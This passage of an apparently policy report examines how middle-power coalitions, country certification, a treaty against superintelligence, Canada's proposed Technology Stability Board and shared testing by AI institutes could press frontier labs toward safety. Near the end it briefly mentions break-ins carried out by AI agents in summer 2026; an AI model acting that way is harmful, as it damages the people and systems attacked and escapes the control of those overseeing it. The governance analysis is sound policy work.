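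Parliament could give the institute the power to demand models from labs. The institute would then see models that a lab would rather withhold, but labs might volunteer less if they feared a penalty for what the testers found. However, the government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

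### What more countries would add

A coalition can threaten to withhold more revenue than any member can alone. The imagined middle power described earlier supplies about 3 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, and a three-month worldwide delay to a new model would cost the company about $2.7 billion in sales. The table shows what happens if several such countries together demand that delay and threaten to exclude the company from their markets for a year.

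| Countries making the threat | Anthropic's yearly sales there | Chance of exclusion needed before it complies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.3 billion | no chance is high enough |
| 2 | $4.5 billion | above 60% |
| 3 | $6.8 billion | above 40% |
| 5 | $11.3 billion | above 24% |
| 10 (all foreign sales) | $22.6 billion | above 12% |

Adding a second country makes the most difference, because a demand that one country could not win alone becomes achievable, though still difficult. Later members help by reducing how credible the threat has to be for the lab to comply.

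Staying in the coalition is harder to justify, because every member has the same reason to leave. If one of five countries leaves, the sales at stake fall to $9 billion and the chance needed rises only from 24 to 30 per cent. Anthropic might well comply anyway, and the country that left would get a safer model without risking its own access.

The US government could make leaving a coalition even more attractive by offering lower tariffs or early access to the next model. In 2025 it negotiated tariffs with Britain, Japan, the EU and South Korea one at a time, and each accepted terms without waiting for the others. A coalition would need to promise its members some help against retaliation, such as shared computing time or a common response to tariffs.

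A joint demand on every lab would also keep rivals from taking a complying lab's customers in most foreign markets, but not in the United States, where Anthropic earns most of its revenue.

### Buyers' groups in energy

During the gas crisis of 2022, EU countries outbid one another for the same cargoes. To stop this happening again, the EU opened a joint purchasing platform, AggregateEU, in April 2023. The platform adds up companies' gas needs and invites suppliers other than Russia to bid. Member states had to make their gas companies register demand equal to at least 15 per cent of the gas needed to fill their storage, but no company had to buy.

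In the first round, in May 2023, buyers asked for 11.6 billion cubic metres and sellers offered 13.4 billion. By the end of the year the platform had matched buyers with offers for about 42 billion, roughly an eighth of what the EU used. Matched companies then negotiated their own contracts in private, so the public figures don't show how much gas they bought. Before the first round, the market price had already fallen to about a tenth of its peak. The European Court of Auditors found in 2024 that the platform's benefit was still unproven.

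The volume gave buyers little power because they kept the right to buy separately. A seller that disliked the platform's terms could approach the same companies outside it. Governments that jointly negotiated with a lab would have the same weakness if each could still sign its own contract. Large members such as Germany or Japan would be the most likely to do so, since they can expect decent terms on their own.

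European gas buyers split in 2022 over Russia's demand for payment in roubles. Poland and Bulgaria refused and lost their Russian gas. Large German and Italian buyers found ways to pay and kept theirs for a few more months, although the European Commission had warned that the payment scheme could break sanctions. Gazprom could reward each company that cooperated simply by continuing to deliver.

Asian gas importers offer a more encouraging example, because they wanted sellers to change their contracts as well as their prices. In March 2017 JERA of Japan, KOGAS of South Korea and CNOOC of China, which together bought about a third of the world's LNG, agreed to press sellers to drop clauses restricting where buyers could send a cargo. That June Japan's competition authority found that some of these clauses probably broke the law, and later contracts became more flexible. LNG was plentiful,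 so sellers might have agreed to this without pressure from the group. But its members could check their own contracts, and none of them had to stop buying gas to support the others. A coalition would find it much easier to maintain a safety condition that had both these features.

### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a global organisation that would certify countries instead of companies, by checking whether each government properly enforced agreed safety standards on the AI developers in its territory. Member countries would ban imports of goods whose production involved AI from an uncertified country, and would stop selling that country specialised chips. Auditing a few dozen regulators is easier than auditing every lab, and the UN's civil aviation agency already audits how well governments supervise their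 airlines.

There is evidence that international blacklists can hurt the countries on them. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 IMF working paper that a listed country's capital inflows fell by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. But the G7 founded the task force, so the main financial centres back its list, and a listed country has to worry about how banks in New York and London will respond.

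In AI, the United States would be the hardest case. If it refused to join, the other members would have to ban everything made with uncertified American AI, which would soon cover a large share of the goods and software they import. Any member that quietly kept importing would have cheaper supplies than the rest. The design could put real pressure on a small country that tried to attract labs with lax rules, provided the United States was a member, but it is much less suited to pressuring the United States itself.

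### A treaty against superintelligence

Conjecture, a London AI company, and the campaign group ControlAI have backed a far more severe agreement, intended to stop anyone from developing superintelligence. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software and refuse AI services from countries outside the agreement. If a country continued dangerous research, members would together move from export controls to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right to use force in self-defence.

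The agreement would take effect only when its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. This addresses the fear of moving first, because no country would bear the economic cost of a threat that is too small to work. The EU and India could just about meet both thresholds without other members. A modest coalition could similarly require outside testing only after enough countries had promised to do the same.

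The penalties are much less credible. Most middle powers trade heavily with the United States, China or both. A member that refused to impose them would keep its trade and its access to the best models, so the incentive to defect grows as the penalties escalate. The drafters accept that even complete isolation might fail once a superpower believed it was close to superintelligence. Members would also have to know what was happening inside labs that had refused inspection, in countries trying to hide it.

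### Canada's board and the G20

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, and its AI minister, Evan Solomon, propose something milder, a Technology Stability Board to deal with AI safety and cybersecurity. Solomon was discussing the idea with other G7 governments by September (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 3 December he told reporters that governments needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

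The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board can't force its members to do anything, but its recommendations often become law because central banks, finance ministries and regulators, including American ones, help write them and then apply them at home. If a technology board excluded the United States, no member could give orders to most frontier labs. If the United States joined, it could weaken any demand it disliked. Either way, the board could still pool incident reports and test results, and members would have little reason to leave because it would ask little of them.

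Britain has similar plans for the G20, whose presidency it holds in 2027. Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that Britain could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards on frontier AI. A few hours earlier, President Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that Canada and nineteen other countries called for stronger oversight in a joint statement that day.

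Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The EU already requires similar practices, so the compact's main value would be in extending them to other countries. The UK government said in a written answer that it will set out its full G20 priorities after the Miami summit (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

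The G20 works by consensus, which gives the United States and China a veto. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against losing control of AI but needs the support of both countries. In September the G20, with China's support, approved American-backed guidelines that favour flexible rules, according to the newsletter Moveable Feed's *The G20 Bets On Light‑Touch AI Rules* (2026). Britain may therefore have to choose between a weak text that everyone signs and a stronger one for a smaller group. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, describes a planned "coalition of the willing" on AI that faces American reservations, disagreements within Britain and a very tight timetable.

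| Design | Who has to join | What members must verify | What a defector gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | the United States, to be effective | whether each government enforces the standards | cheaper imports made with uncertified AI |
| Treaty against superintelligence | 20% of world output and population | secret research in hostile countries | trade with superpowers and the best models |
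| Technology Stability Board | several G7 governments, ideally including the United States | whatever members agree to share | very little |
| Manchester Compact | the whole G20, or a willing group | incident reports and independent checks | little, unless it includes penalties |

The coalition designs that would put the most pressure on labs also give members the most reason to leave. Governments have so far preferred declarations. In November, Canada signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security alongside other governments and Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). The labs' signatures are welcome, but they suggest the companies didn't expect the declaration to burden them much.

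### Waiting for a crisis, or sharing the tests

There is some interest in doing more. According to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), middle powers increasingly recognise that they need to cooperate. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that policy specialists who met at the British High Commission in Ottawa discussed a group that Canada might lead, and that some doubted the United States was a "good-faith actor" on safety.

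Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that a crisis could make serious coordination possible, and advises governments to prepare modular treaties and red lines that they could adopt quickly. The 1973 oil embargo led to the creation of the International Energy Agency about a year later. But the embargo hurt many importers at once, so they shared an interest in sharing oil. After an AI disaster, some governments might want to restrict the labs, while others might want the labs' best models for their own defence. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 have so far led to several statements but no joint penalties.

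Governments could start sooner with something like the Access Consortium, in which the medicines regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and Britain share the work of assessing new drugs. Drug companies often apply late in small markets because each application costs money and brings in few sales. A joint review makes all five markets more attractive.

The AI institutes of Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea could accept one another's tests of a new model. A lab would then face one set of tests instead of four, and smaller institutes would see results that they couldn't produce themselves. A country that left the group would lose access to those results and be worse off. The group couldn't force a lab to hold back a model, and it would need firm rules to keep the lab's secrets. But if OpenAI expects all four governments to ask for testing, giving one joint team four weeks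 with a model would be less work than dealing with each government separately.
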